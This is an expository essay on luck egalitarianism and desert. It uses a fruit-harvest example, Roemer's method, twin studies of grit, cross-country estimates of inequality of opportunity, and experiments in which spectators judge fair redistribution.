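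Roemer describes a disagreement with a collaborator who wanted to include brain scans among the circumstances in a study of several countries. He objected that every action corresponds to some state of the brain, whether or not the person is responsible for it, so finding the brain state behind Cleo's perseverance would not show that the perseverance isn't her own. He would accept such data as an excuse only if there were a causal theory of how people come to act.

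That condition is a sensible guide for research but a strange test of responsibility. If a scientist works out why Ben went home, Ben doesn't become less responsible for going. Roemer could reply that responsibility is a social practice, which people revise as they learn more, but we would still need to know which discoveries should lead them to revise it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes more definite tests. Fischer and Ravizza require people to act from a process that responds suitably to reasons. Cleo passes if she would have gone home on learning that a storm was coming or that the remaining fruit was rotten. If she would have kept picking anyway, her long hours would look more like a compulsion. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson ask whether an action is properly related to the person's real self. Cleo passes this test if she stayed because she cares about finishing what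 she starts, even if she learned to care about it from her parents.

These are good reasons to credit Cleo with her effort, but they don't fully justify her having more than someone else. Ana also responded to reasons when she stayed for 20 baskets an hour, and so did Ben when he left rather than stay for 10. The more sensibly people respond to reasons, the more closely their effort will follow the rewards on offer, which often depend on talent. The encyclopedia entry makes the related point that people may be responsible for their choices but have faced very different options, so a compatibilist can still think that choice justifies little inequality.

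Compatibilism therefore supports Cleo's claim more than Ana's. Cleo and Ben pick at the same speed and could earn the same for another hour, so the difference in their hours is a much better reason for unequal shares. It would be a weaker reason if Ben had been exhausted or had a sick child at home, even though he would still have been responsible for leaving.

### Hurley's two islands

Hurley argues that even if the compatibilists are wrong and all effort is luck, it doesn't follow that the growers should have equal shares. In an example retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people are stranded on different islands, one fertile and one barren, so their inequality is pure luck. Then a powerful outsider who favours equality leaves a shipload of fertiliser on the barren island, and the two become equally well off. Neither had any control over this, so their equality is as much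 a matter of luck as their inequality was.

Hurley concludes that the aim of removing luck can't justify equality or determine what it requires. If nobody is responsible for any part of the harvest, Ana isn't responsible for having 400 baskets, but nobody would be responsible for their share under an equal split of 350 each, or under any other division.

Luck egalitarians reply that they want to remove luck's unequal effects on people's interests, not luck itself. In the same way, a programme that favours women in university admissions can offset the effects of discrimination without undoing the discrimination. Arneson treats equality as the starting point and uses responsibility to decide which departures from it are acceptable. Cohen similarly says that opposition to luck is too much a part of the egalitarian position to serve as an argument for it. He adds that an equal division can be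 unfair if it ignores people's choices.

These replies explain what luck egalitarians believe, but anyone who makes them concedes Hurley's main point. The growers need some other reason to start from equal shares, as Nozick argued about undeserved talent.

### Genes and persistence

Rawls's doubt about character is partly empirical. Researchers usually use twin studies to estimate how much of the difference between people in traits such as perseverance comes from genes. Identical twins share almost all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in perseverance, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. If the correlation were 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, doubling the difference would give a heritability of 40 percent, meaning that genetic differences account for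 40 percent of the variation in that population. The calculation assumes that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

*Genetic and environmental architecture of conscientiousness in adolescence* is a twin study of conscientiousness, self-control, effortful control and grit (perseverance in pursuing long-term goals) in about 2,000 pairs of Japanese adolescents. One aim was to learn whether grit has genetic sources of its own or is mostly the same trait as conscientiousness. Twin studies have tended to attribute around 40 to 50 percent of the variation in personality traits to genes, and a broadly similar share of the variation in long-run earnings.

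The connection between such traits and success is less clear. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* cites recent meta-analyses in which grit is only weakly associated with achievement. It also cites a study by Lechner and colleagues of a nationally representative sample of German workers, which found that grit was associated with income, job prestige and job satisfaction after controlling for cognitive ability and social background. That study, *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale*, also found little variation in grit across social groups.

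That last result may not support Sher's view that people can be similar in their ability to make an effort even when they use it differently, because people may judge their own perseverance by comparison with those around them. A pupil who studies 15 hours a week among friends who study 10 may call himself hard-working, while one who studies 20 hours among friends who do the same may not. If so, self-reported grit could, like Roemer's ranks, hide differences between groups in how much people actually do.

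Even a precise figure for the heritability of perseverance would not settle who is responsible for their effort. Heritability measures how much of the variation across a population is associated with genetic differences, so a figure of 40 percent doesn't mean that genes produced 40 percent of one person's perseverance. If every child had the same upbringing, heritability would rise because upbringing could no longer explain any of the variation, but nobody would be less responsible for working hard as a result.

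The other 60 percent includes upbringing, chance events and errors of measurement, so it doesn't measure free choice either. People don't choose their parents' genes or habits, so the split between nature and nurture matters little to someone who thinks that any unchosen cause removes responsibility. A compatibilist cares about how people come to act, and a disposition to persevere can respond to reasons whether it comes from genes, upbringing or both.

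### How much income inequality circumstances predict

Economists use Roemer's types to estimate how much of income inequality is associated with people's circumstances. In the most common method, they replace each person's income with the average for that person's type, measure the remaining inequality, and divide it by actual inequality. Suppose two people from poor families earn 10 and 30, and two from rich families earn 30 and 50. Replacing their incomes with the averages gives 20, 20, 40 and 40. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything, falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. By this measure, circumstances account for two-thirds of the inequality.

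When inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, the shares attributed to circumstances and effort can add up to more than the whole. If we instead remove the gap between the types and keep the differences within them, the incomes become 20, 40, 20 and 40, and the Gini coefficient is again about 0.17, so the differences within the types also account for two-thirds. Another index, the mean log deviation, avoids this problem because it divides exactly into inequality between types and inequality within them. It attributes only 40 percent of the inequality in this example to circumstances.

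*Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility* (Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues, 2026) applied both indices to 196 household surveys from 72 countries. Each survey recorded at least five of seven circumstances: place of birth, sex, ethnicity, and the education and occupation of each parent. An algorithm grouped adults by the circumstances that best predicted their household income or, in some poorer countries, household spending. The table gives the latest estimates for six countries with income data.

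| Country and year | Share predicted by circumstances, Gini | Share predicted by circumstances, mean log deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2019 | 26.9% | 5.6% |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | 29.5% | 7.9% |
| Sweden, 2019 | 34.0% | 10.0% |
| United States, 2014 | 41.6% | 15.2% |
| Brazil, 2014 | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| South Africa, 2017 | 76.7% | 52.1% |

The average share was 40.9 percent using the Gini coefficient, the index Ferreira and colleagues emphasise. The American figure is about two-fifths on one index and less than one-sixth on the other, so a single percentage is hard to interpret unless we know the index. These six countries rank in the same order on both indices, which makes the comparison between them more reliable than any one figure. The estimates also ignore inequality within households, so they probably understate the importance of sex.

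Researchers usually regard such estimates as lower bounds because surveys omit many circumstances. Two people whose parents had the same jobs and schooling may have had very different teachers, health or inborn talents, and the method attributes none of the resulting income difference to circumstances. But estimates can also be too high if researchers divide a small sample into too many types, because chance differences between a few people will then look like effects of their backgrounds. *The roots of inequality* (Brunori, Hufe and Mahler, 2023) uses data from 31 European countries to show that arbitrary choices of model can distort the results, and proposes algorithms that balance the two kinds of error. Ferreira and colleagues use such algorithms.

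In Sweden, estimates of how much circumstance affects income depend heavily on what researchers can observe. Adermon, Brandén and Nybom (2025), in *The Relationship Between Intergenerational Mobility and Equality of Opportunity*, used population registers to study long-run income. The correlation between fathers' and children's income ranks was about 0.25, so a father's rank alone predicts only about 6 percent of the variation in his children's ranks. Factors that siblings share accounted for 27 percent of the variation in income. A large set of recorded circumstances predicted 39 percent of inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient. These percentages aren't strictly comparable because they use different measures, but Adermon and colleagues say that looking only at parents' income misses much of the influence of family background.

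Income differences that circumstances don't predict can come from luck in adult life, such as joining a firm just before it expands, and from mistakes in the data, as well as from effort. The estimates also don't show that changing a circumstance would change anyone's income by the predicted amount. For example, parents' education may predict children's income partly because it goes together with other advantages that the surveys don't record.

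Calling the estimates lower bounds on unfair inequality also assumes that Roemer is right about effort. If people from some families earn more because their upbringing led them to work longer hours, the method counts the extra income as an effect of circumstances. A compatibilist who thinks these people are still responsible for how long they work may regard part of that income as fair. Circumstances could then account for more than 41.6 percent of inequality in the United States, even if less than 41.6 percent of it is unfair.

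## How much reward a choice or contribution can justify

Even if researchers could separate effort from circumstance perfectly, the growers would still not know how to divide the harvest. They would know that Cleo chose to work longer than Ben and that this may entitle her to more, but not whether she should get one extra basket or a thousand.

### The problem of stakes

Suppose Ben goes home after ten hours instead of twenty because he would rather rest, and the harvest falls from 1,400 baskets to 1,300. The rule the growers follow determines how much he loses by leaving early.

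| Rule | Ben's share if he stays | Ben's share if he leaves | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, whatever anyone does | 350 | 325 | 25 |
| Each keeps what they pick | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal pay for each hour | 280 | 144 | 136 |
| Equal pay for each hour, but nothing for anyone who leaves early | 280 | 0 | 280 |

Ben makes the same free choice under every rule, and each time he loses baskets because of it. Someone who says only that people should bear the consequences of their choices has no grounds to object to the harshest rule, even though it leaves Ben with nothing for ten hours of work.

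Olsaretti, in *Responsibility and the Consequences of Choice* (2009), argues that any theory of justice therefore needs a principle of stakes, an account of what consequences choices should have, and that the principles egalitarians seem to take for granted are implausible. Elford (2018), in *When Is Inequality Fair?*, explains the gap with a distinction from Scanlon. Ben is responsible for leaving in the sense that the decision was his, but this doesn't settle which losses he must accept because of it.

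One answer is that people should accept whatever reward the market gives their choices. Dworkin's island auction suggests a defence of this, since a price reflects what other people would have given for the same thing. But his bidders start with equal resources, unlike people in real markets. Suppose two shop assistants ask to work half their usual hours. One works where labour is scarce and loses half her pay, while the other works where it is plentiful and loses her job. They made the same choice, and the difference in what they lost is brute luck. Market rewards also depend on employment law and taxes, which are among the rules we are trying to judge.

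Another answer is that people should bear only the consequences they deserve. This explains why a driver who makes an illegal turn should pay a fine but not die by the road. Olsaretti doubts that luck egalitarians can use desert to settle which consequences people should bear. Brouwer and Van der Deijl reply in *Can Desert Solve the Problem of Stakes?* that a simple version of the idea survives her argument. Desert does seem to rule out wildly excessive penalties, but it is less obvious how anyone could use it to decide whether Ben should lose 100 baskets or 136 by resting.

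We could instead choose the stakes that have the best effects. The growers might make pickers lose enough for leaving early to keep the harvest large, but not so much that an exhausted picker can't go home. This at least gives the growers a way to calculate the loss. Elford objects that an inequality may be justified because it makes everyone richer, yet still be unfair in one respect. If the growers take 150 baskets from Ben to discourage Ana from leaving, he can accept that the rule is useful and still ask why he should lose so much to influence her.

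Cohen doubted that choice alone makes any inequality fair. In an example Elford discusses, two people who each have $100,000 bet half of it on a coin toss, leaving one with $150,000 and the other with $50,000. Cohen calls the result legitimate, because the loser can't complain that anyone wronged him. But Cohen still thinks it's unfair, because the equality that made the original distribution fair is gone. A natural reply is that only unchosen inequality is unfair. Elford agrees, but notes that this merely asserts what Cohen denies. Cohen's doubt is more troubling in the gamblers' case than in Cleo's, because she gave up twenty hours of free time for her extra baskets, while the winner of the toss made no sacrifice that the loser didn't also make.

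### A rescuer, a software founder and a burning harvest

Brouwer and Mulligan (2018), in *Why not be a desertist?*, argue that luck egalitarians get rewards wrong because they ask what people chose instead of what they contributed. They compare luck egalitarianism with desertism in three cases, basing desert on contribution and setting aside any other values either side might add.

Tracy finds her neighbour Shirley trapped in a burning house. She calls the fire brigade, but when Shirley's cries stop, she climbs in and carries her out. Shirley survives, and Tracy needs expensive treatment for burns. According to Brouwer and Mulligan, a luck egalitarian can't justify compensating Tracy, because she chose to go in and had control over that choice, but a desertist can, because she made a large contribution.

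The political philosopher Zofia Stemplowska offers luck egalitarians a way to help Tracy. She argues that people should bear the costs of their choices only if they faced equal options. If everyone shares a duty to save people in danger, Tracy has done more than her share, and the others should make up the difference. Brouwer and Mulligan answer that entering a burning house goes beyond anyone's duty, and that nobody would have blamed Tracy for staying outside. That is true, but people with no duty to risk their lives may still have a duty to share the costs when a neighbour does. Luck egalitarians have a good reason to accept this duty, because the fire was bad brute luck for Shirley and Tracy's choice only changed who suffered from it. With this change, Stemplowska's reply seems to succeed.

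Nir Eyal's *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice* revises the luck egalitarian principle so that a disadvantage someone freely chose to risk can still be unjust unless the choice was culpable, meaning free and at least somewhat wrong. On this view, Tracy has a claim because she did nothing wrong. Brouwer and Mulligan object that the state would have to decide which choices are wrong, which many liberals want it to avoid, but admit that their own view has a similar problem.

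Brouwer and Mulligan's better objection to Eyal's principle is that it makes some rewards too large. Suppose a woman saves a neighbour's baby while her own uninsured mansion burns down. The principle seems to require other people to give her millions of dollars to make up for the house. Brouwer and Mulligan think she deserves thanks, admiration and some compensation, but not the house's full value, because the reward should depend on her contribution, not her loss.

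This is plausible for the mansion, but it causes problems in Tracy's case. If two people had carried Shirley out together and only one had been burned, they would deserve the same reward for their equal contributions, but only one would have a hospital bill. And if Tracy had reached Shirley too late, she would have had the same burns and contributed nothing. Eyal can explain why Tracy should still get help, but his principle gives the wrong result in other cases. A friendly bet isn't culpable, so the loser of Cohen's coin toss could demand his money back, and Ben could demand the baskets he lost by going home early, unless his extra rest makes up for them.

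Brouwer and Mulligan's next case is Bill Gates, who set out to put a personal computer in every home and succeeded through intelligence, hard work and the luck of having wealthy parents. They say a luck egalitarian must take his wealth and give it to people with worse luck, because he chose none of these advantages, not even his diligence. A desertist can let him keep some of it because he contributed so much. How much he keeps depends on which kinds of luck reduce desert.

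This is Ana's case with larger numbers, so a luck egalitarian who isn't persuaded by her 400 baskets won't be persuaded by his billions, and neither will some desertists. Vallentyne (2003), in *Brute Luck Equality and Desert*, argues that any plausible theory of desert must stop unchosen opportunities from affecting how much people deserve. He suggests that if Able and Infirm each produce 70 percent of the most they could, they may deserve the same for their choices, even though Infirm produces far less. Suppose that each grower could have picked for at most forty hours. Then Ana, Ben and Dev each picked half of what they could, and Cleo picked all of it. Dividing the harvest by desert, measured this way, gives the same shares as equal hourly pay.

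Brouwer and Mulligan give an example that is more troublesome for luck egalitarians. Ann chose to have a child, while Nancy became pregnant because her contraception failed. Both stay at home to raise their children. If raising children is a contribution to society, a desertist will say that both mothers deserve an income for it. A luck egalitarian seems to have a reason to compensate Nancy but not Ann. Since the women do the same useful work, it is hard to see why an accident should entitle only one of them to payment.

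Even if Brouwer and Mulligan are right that contribution matters, they don't work out how large Gates's reward should be. They remark elsewhere that a runner may deserve a medal for his performance, but not a multi-billion-dollar fortune. A desertist who thinks a software founder does deserve such a fortune has to explain how the two cases differ. Saying that the founder contributed far more helps only if we know how much reward a given contribution deserves.

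Brouwer and Mulligan's last case is about how much people receive. The government of Ludville, a farming state, knows exactly which inequalities come from brute luck and removes them every year. It also burns a huge share of what people produce. Almost everyone lives close to starvation, and some die when the harvest is bad. The remaining inequalities come from choices, such as working longer, so a luck egalitarian finds nothing unjust in the distribution. Brouwer and Mulligan reply that people who contribute deserve a certain amount in return, however their neighbours are doing, and that people in Ludville receive less than they deserve.

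The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks equality is about comparative fairness, or how people fare in relation to one another. On this view, luck egalitarians can condemn Ludville by appealing to other values, because they never meant their principle to explain everything that can go wrong. Brouwer and Mulligan prefer a theory that needs fewer principles, and complain that Temkin doesn't say how fairness ranks against rights or communal values. They also suspect he is a desertist, since he objects to undeserved disadvantage only among people who are equally deserving.

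Temkin denies this with an example of two equally deserving people, only one of whom has children. The parent has less to spend on himself, and Temkin thinks this is fair, even though desert seems to require that the two be equally well off. Brouwer and Mulligan answer that people can deserve an income and then spend it as they like. Someone who buys a book with deserved money, for example, suffers no injustice. This is a good defence of basing desert on contribution, but it doesn't rescue the argument from Ludville. A theory of when some people may have more than others need not explain why it is wrong to burn food. Desertists also need other values to justify feeding people who contribute nothing, like the sick grower.

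Some desertists would have no more grounds to object to Ludville than luck egalitarians do. They think people deserve only a certain proportion of whatever there is, so burning half the harvest doesn't deprive anyone of what they deserve. Only those who believe people deserve particular amounts can object on grounds of desert.

### Kagan's case for replacing equality with desert

Non-comparative, or absolute, desert is what a person deserves, considered alone. Comparative desert concerns how well one person is doing relative to others, given what each deserves. The philosopher Shelly Kagan uses both ideas to argue that desert should replace equality as an ideal. Weber sets out Kagan's argument and the main replies in *Should Desert Replace Equality?*

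Kagan pictures a person's absolute desert as a mountain whose peak marks the level of well-being the person deserves. An outcome gets worse as someone moves away from the peak in either direction, so it is bad to have more than one deserves as well as less. He also thinks each further unit matters more as the distance from the peak grows. This lets him explain many judgments that seem to favour equality. If two people are equally deserving and both have less than they deserve, the worse-off one is further from the peak, so a desertist would help that person first.

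Equality and desert conflict when the worse-off person is less deserving. Suppose A deserves 20 units of well-being and has 10, while B deserves 5 and has 8, and we can give one more unit to either. An egalitarian has a reason to help B, who has less, but a desertist will help A, who has half of what he deserves while B already has more than he deserves. In Kagan's version, A is a saint and B is a sinner. He thinks there is no reason at all to favour the sinner, so an egalitarian can't answer him just by saying that A's claim outweighs B's.

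An egalitarian could adopt the weaker view that equality matters only when desert doesn't oppose it. Kagan therefore changes the case so that both people fall equally far short of what they deserve, as when A has 17 units and B has 2. If equality broke ties, we should help B, but Kagan thinks B still has no stronger claim than A. Malcai and Segev, in *The Imperialism of Desert*, discuss a more sweeping view, on which desert is a basic value and others, such as equality, derive from it.

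Olsaretti has the opposite intuition. Feldman proposes a formula that scores an outcome for desert and for equality and adds the two scores. In his example, a sinner deserves −5 and has −3, while a saint deserves 10 and has 8. Giving one unit to the sinner scores 16.5 for desert and 2.4 for equality, or 18.9 in total. Giving it to the saint scores 19 and 1.8, or 20.8. Feldman can therefore agree that we should help the saint and still count equality. But his formula leaves some reason to help the sinner, and Kagan denies that there is any. Weber also points out that Feldman chooses the numbers so freely that he could get almost any result from them.

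Weber's own reply is more persuasive. He agrees with Kagan about saints and sinners, but most people are neither. If two ordinary people differ only slightly in what they deserve, he thinks the worse-off one does have a claim based on equality. The claim weakens as the difference in desert grows, and disappears before the difference is as large as that between a saint and a sinner. Weber suspects our intuitions work this way because we doubt anyone can measure small differences in desert. That doubt seems even more reasonable about pay, because the measures of contribution give such different results.

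It is also hard to draw conclusions about wages from Kagan's examples, because his saint deserves happiness for being good. Hurka argues that what people deserve must suit the reason they deserve it, so virtue deserves happiness and useful work deserves income. Picking slowly doesn't make Ben a sinner, so we can agree that there is no reason to give a sinner more than he deserves and still think Ben's smaller share is a reason to help him.

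### Sharing luck equally

Vallentyne describes an egalitarian view that agrees with Kagan about the saint and the sinner. He compares it with desertism without defending either, but Weber uses it to reply to Kagan. The view begins by distinguishing neutralising luck from sharing it. In Vallentyne's example, one person lies on the beach, and a fish worth 10 units washes up beside him. Another sensibly goes fishing, knowing she may catch nothing, and comes home empty-handed. Suppose he deserves nothing and she deserves 10.

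A desertist gives her the whole fish. That neutralises his luck, because it no longer affects what anyone gets. But the fish came by brute luck, so someone who thinks people should share such luck equally will give each of them 5 units. The growers faced the same choice over the 200 baskets that came from Dev's bought training.

Vallentyne shows that the two views can agree if people know the rules and can foresee the results of their choices. If the islanders had announced that they would tax lucky finds and reward sensible fishing, her 10 units would be an expected result of going out rather than brute luck, so she wouldn't have to share them. In practice, people rarely know what reward to expect, so the conflict remains.

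Weber supposes that only luck has separated A and B from what they deserve, and that they should share this luck equally. A has 10 units but deserves 20, and B has 8 but deserves 5, so together they have had 7 units of bad luck. If they share it equally, each ends up 3.5 units below what he deserves, so A rises to 16.5 and B falls to 1.5. This supports Kagan's judgment that an extra unit should go to A, but few egalitarians will want to take 6.5 units from B, who already has less. Dividing the same 18 units in proportion to desert would leave B with 3.6. Weber admits that taking from the worse-off may be hard to accept when nobody is a saint or a sinner, and he suggests sharing luck only where doing so reduces inequality.

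### Amounts or ratios

Arneson thinks people don't deserve fixed amounts of well-being, which Kagan represents as the peaks of mountains on a graph. Suppose everyone has exactly what they deserve, and then a country discovers oil that triples everyone's well-being. If people deserved fixed amounts, they would all now have far too much. Arneson finds nothing wrong with this outcome in terms of desert, and he concludes that desert is entirely comparative, meaning that it concerns only how well off people are relative to one another.

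Hurka reaches the same conclusion about income. If a poor economy and a rich one both pay people in proportion to their contributions and effort, and people in the two are equally happy, Hurka sees no difference in how far they get what they deserve. Punishment is different, because a country that executed car thieves and punished other crimes in proportion would be treating the thieves unjustly even though the ratios were correct.

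Weber tries to keep the idea that people deserve absolute amounts by letting those amounts vary with a society's resources. A child who takes out the rubbish might deserve 50 cents in a poor family and two or three dollars in a richer one. This can explain why discovering oil differs from seizing a neighbour's oilfields. A discovery raises what people deserve, but theft doesn't, so the thieves have too much even if they divide the profits in the right ratios. Varying the amounts also gives Brouwer and Mulligan their best account of Ludville, where the government burns half the harvest. A storm that destroyed as much would reduce what the farmers deserve, but the government is withholding food that was available.

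On Weber's view, though, people's contributions settle only the ratio between their rewards, while the size of each reward comes from how much there is to share. A ratio is still much more informative than the claim that one person deserves more. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith deserves 10 units of welfare and has none, while Jones deserves 20 and already has 100. If each unit counts for twice as much when it goes to Jones, he should get the next 10 units as well. But someone who thinks Jones should have twice as much as Smith in total will give them to Smith.

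Paying people in proportion to their contributions doesn't limit how much anyone earns. Hurka describes how, in professional sport, a team lures a star away with a higher salary, other stars demand the same because they contribute as much, and lesser players' pay goes up in proportion. Each increase can keep the players' pay in line with what they contribute to their teams, no matter how much more they all earn than nurses. Someone who believes pay should match what people deserve, and who thinks the players earn too much, has to compare a season of football with a year of nursing. Knowing how much players contribute relative to one another isn't enough to make that comparison.

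## What people judge to be fair, and what that proves

Desertists such as Mulligan rely partly on surveys and experiments about what people find fair. In much of this research, economists pay people for work and then let someone change the payments.

### The spectator experiment

In 2007, the Norwegian economist Alexander Cappelen and colleagues published an early experiment in which participants produced the money they divided. The amount depended on how much they chose to invest and on a rate of return that the researchers assigned. Each participant then proposed how to divide a pair's total. Some seemed to favour equal shares, some shares in proportion to investment, and some letting people keep whatever they had produced. Because participants might take home some of the money, the researchers had to separate participants' views of fairness from their self-interest.

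Later experiments give the decision to a spectator who has nothing to gain. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Each spectator learned about two online workers who had done the same task. One had earned $6 and the other nothing, and the spectator could move money between them. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the $6, and others learned that the more productive worker had received it. For a third group, a lottery had again decided, but every dollar they gave the loser cost the winner two.

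When a lottery had decided who got the money, 53.5 percent of Americans and 78.4 percent of Norwegians split it equally. When productivity had decided, only 15.3 percent of Americans and 35.6 percent of Norwegians did. Making redistribution costly had almost no effect in either country.

Almås and colleagues used these choices to estimate how many people held each of three views. Egalitarians split the money equally even when one worker was more productive. Libertarians let even a lottery winner keep everything. Meritocrats think that productivity can justify a larger share but luck can't. Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers estimated the share of meritocrats by taking the share of one group who favoured the productive worker and subtracting the share of another group who favoured the lucky one.

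*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 271 Cornell MBA students, many of whom will probably become managers.

| Spectators | Egalitarian | Libertarian | Meritocratic | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 15.3% | 29.4% | 37.5% | 17.8% |
| Norwegian adults | 35.6% | 13.8% | 42.5% | 8.1% |
| Cornell MBA students | 9.9% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 44.3% |

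Many of the students who fit none of the three views gave the loser more when luck had decided the winner than when performance had, but still let the lucky winner keep more than half. The students also accepted more inequality than other Americans, and the difference was much larger for luck than for performance. On a scale where 0 is an equal split and 1 leaves the winner with everything, the students chose an average of 0.43 for luck and 0.61 for performance, compared with averages of 0.29 and 0.57 across four representative American samples. They were also unusual in accepting clearly more inequality when redistribution was costly.

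*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The source of an inequality affected people's choices much more than the cost of reducing it. Views differed between countries mostly on whether inequality caused by luck is fair, and the meritocratic view was most common in the West. AlphaGalileo's summary of the study, *Luck or merit?*, reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from pure chance.

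This is awkward for both desertists and luck egalitarians, who think a lottery is a poor reason for one worker to have more than another. More people agree that a better performer may have more, but they have different reasons. A libertarian lets the productive worker keep the $6 for the same reason she lets the lottery winner keep it, so her choice is not evidence that she believes in desert.

Accepting inequality in an experiment also doesn't mean accepting it in one's own country. The study of 60 countries found that people generally believe luck shapes inequality more than merit does. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025), which used surveys and experiments in the United States and five European countries, found that beliefs about merit strongly predicted meritocrats' views on taxes and transfers, but predicted other people's views less well. Two meritocrats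 can agree that Ana should have more than Ben but disagree about whether surgeons' incomes owe more to merit or to luck.

### Luck that works through opportunities

Luck in real economies usually gives someone an advantage, such as Dev's training, and the person still has to do the work. It seldom decides the outcome outright, as a coin toss does. In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024) compared how 1,170 American spectators judged the two kinds of luck. Pairs of workers competed for a prize. In some pairs, either a coin toss or the number of completed tasks decided the winner, and spectators knew how likely the coin toss was. In others, the researchers multiplied the number of tasks each worker completed by a randomly assigned number, and the higher total won.

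Spectators moved 27.6 percent of the prize to the loser when luck came from a coin toss, but only 23.3 percent when it came from unequal multipliers, even though the comparison held constant the probability that the better performer had lost.

One reason seems to be that people underestimate small advantages. Suppose two evenly matched workers compete many times, and a slightly higher multiplier lets one of them win three contests in four instead of two. In a third of her wins, the other worker did more. Evenly matched workers often finish close together, so a small advantage can change many results, but each further increase changes fewer. Spectators responded as if each increase mattered equally. When Preuss and colleagues told them how likely it was that the better performer had won, the difference in how they responded to the two kinds of luck shrank significantly.

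So spectators tolerated unequal opportunities at least partly because they misjudged probabilities. If people accept Dev's larger share because they underestimate how much his training helped him, their acceptance is poor evidence that the share is fair.

### Effort that circumstances have shaped

Spectators may also have to judge people whose circumstances affected how hard they worked. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre 2023) studied this with online workers who collected email addresses and could stop whenever they liked. A lottery gave some workers 50 cents a task and others 10 cents. Workers who knew their rate completed an average of 16.8 tasks at the high rate and 5 at the low one.

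In the main experiment, 653 American spectators divided the earnings of two workers, one with a high pay rate and one with a low pay rate. Some spectators were told that both workers had chosen how much to do before they knew their rates, and others were told that both had known their rates from the start. The numbers of completed tasks were the same in both versions. A spectator who wants to correct for circumstances should give the low-rate worker more in the second version, because his low rate had discouraged him.

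The low-rate worker got 44.1 percent of the money in the first version and 43.6 percent in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. He would have had only 31.9 percent without the spectators' help, so they made up for much of the direct effect of his low rate, but they gave him nothing extra for having had less reason to work.

Spectators knew that the rate affected how much workers did. On average, they guessed that workers did about 3.5 times as much at the high rate, close to the true figure of 3.3. Reminding them of this just before they decided made no difference. In another experiment, Andre had workers commit to how much they would do at each rate, so that he could tell spectators what a low-rate worker would have done at the high rate. Spectators gave the low-rate worker 9.7 percentage points more when they learned that he would have matched the high-rate worker than when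 they learned that he would have done no more than he did.

Using choices made with this information, Andre estimates that 40 percent of Americans reward people for the work they actually did. One such spectator explained, "I went with what was. Not what could've been." An estimated 28 percent reward people for what they would have done in equal circumstances, and the rest are libertarians and egalitarians in roughly equal numbers.

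That position is defensible, and it fits Beatrice's objection to getting less than Claude for working just as hard. The position of the 28 percent is also defensible, and is close to the idea behind Roemer's method. But Andre's results suggest that these people don't act on it when they don't know what a worker would have done at the high rate. Suppose a spectator would give a worker 30 percent if she knew he would have done no more at that rate, and 50 percent if she knew he would have matched the other worker. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her own view seems to imply giving him about 40 percent. Yet spectators without this information gave roughly what they would have given had they known the worker would do no more.

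Andre found something similar in stories about more familiar situations. In one, a black employee doesn't work hard for a promotion because his racist boss has never promoted anyone of colour. A white colleague works hard and gets the promotion and a $10,000 bonus. On average, spectators gave the black employee 14 percent of the bonus. In a separate survey, 81 percent of participants said the employees' unequal circumstances were unfair, but 96 percent said it was fair that their different choices led to unequal outcomes. The wording may have encouraged that answer by drawing attention to the choices. Still, it is hard to see why the black employee should have worked for a promotion he couldn't get.

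### Experiments on inborn talent

None of these experiments directly tests whether people think Ana should have more than Ben for the same hours. Almås and colleagues told spectators who was more productive, but not whether that worker was more able or had tried harder. Andre chose a task that depended on effort rather than skill. The multipliers in the experiment on opportunities come closer because, like Ana's gift, they turn the same work into a larger result. Preuss and colleagues say the multipliers could represent inborn ability or acquired skill. But Mulligan thinks a talent is part of who someone is, which isn't true of a multiplier assigned by lottery.

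The philosophers Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols separated talent from effort in *Is Desert in the Details?* (2011). They asked some participants whether people deserve the extra money they earn solely because of genetic advantages. Others read about two jazz singers who practise equally hard, one of whom attracts larger audiences and earns more because her genes make her a better singer. Participants were more willing to say that the gifted singer deserved her higher income than to say that people in general deserve income from genetic advantages.

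These answers seem inconsistent, since the singer is an example of what the general question describes. In *Intuition about Justice* (2024), Brouwer and Mulligan prefer concrete cases, citing a passage from Adam Smith, which Freiman and Nichols also quote, that argues we see merit clearly only in particular instances. This is a good reason to test principles against examples, but details can also introduce considerations unrelated to desert. The singer's audience chose to pay her, as Wilt Chamberlain's did, so some participants may have approved of the free exchange rather than of rewards for talent. Participants might answer differently about growers who share one harvest, because nobody chose to pay Ana.

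People may also think it unfair that Ben was born without Ana's gift. Hayek and Rawls deny that a natural fact can be unjust in itself. Allard and Cova's *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality* reports a test of whether ordinary speakers use "unfair" so strictly. Participants read about a disease that kills one in a hundred young adults. 66 percent called the situation unfair when the cause was genetic and nobody could treat the disease, and 95 percent did when a treatment existed but society had decided not to pay for it. Many people evidently think that nature can be unfair, though they may react less strongly to slow fruit-picking than to early death.

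### Whether intuitions favour desert

In their 2024 review, Brouwer and Mulligan argue that ordinary intuitions fit luck egalitarianism better than strict equality or libertarianism, but fit desert best. They conclude that the evidence favours desert for each of three kinds of luck on which the theories disagree: gambles that pay off, unchosen good luck and unchosen bad luck.

Brouwer and Mulligan had defended desert against luck egalitarianism before they wrote the review. That doesn't make their conclusion wrong, and they explain how they searched for studies and admit they may have missed some. They leave out gambles that go badly because they found too little research on them. Leaving these out probably didn't favor their view, since such gambles include the choice of a rescuer like Tracy, whom they think luck egalitarians treat unfairly.

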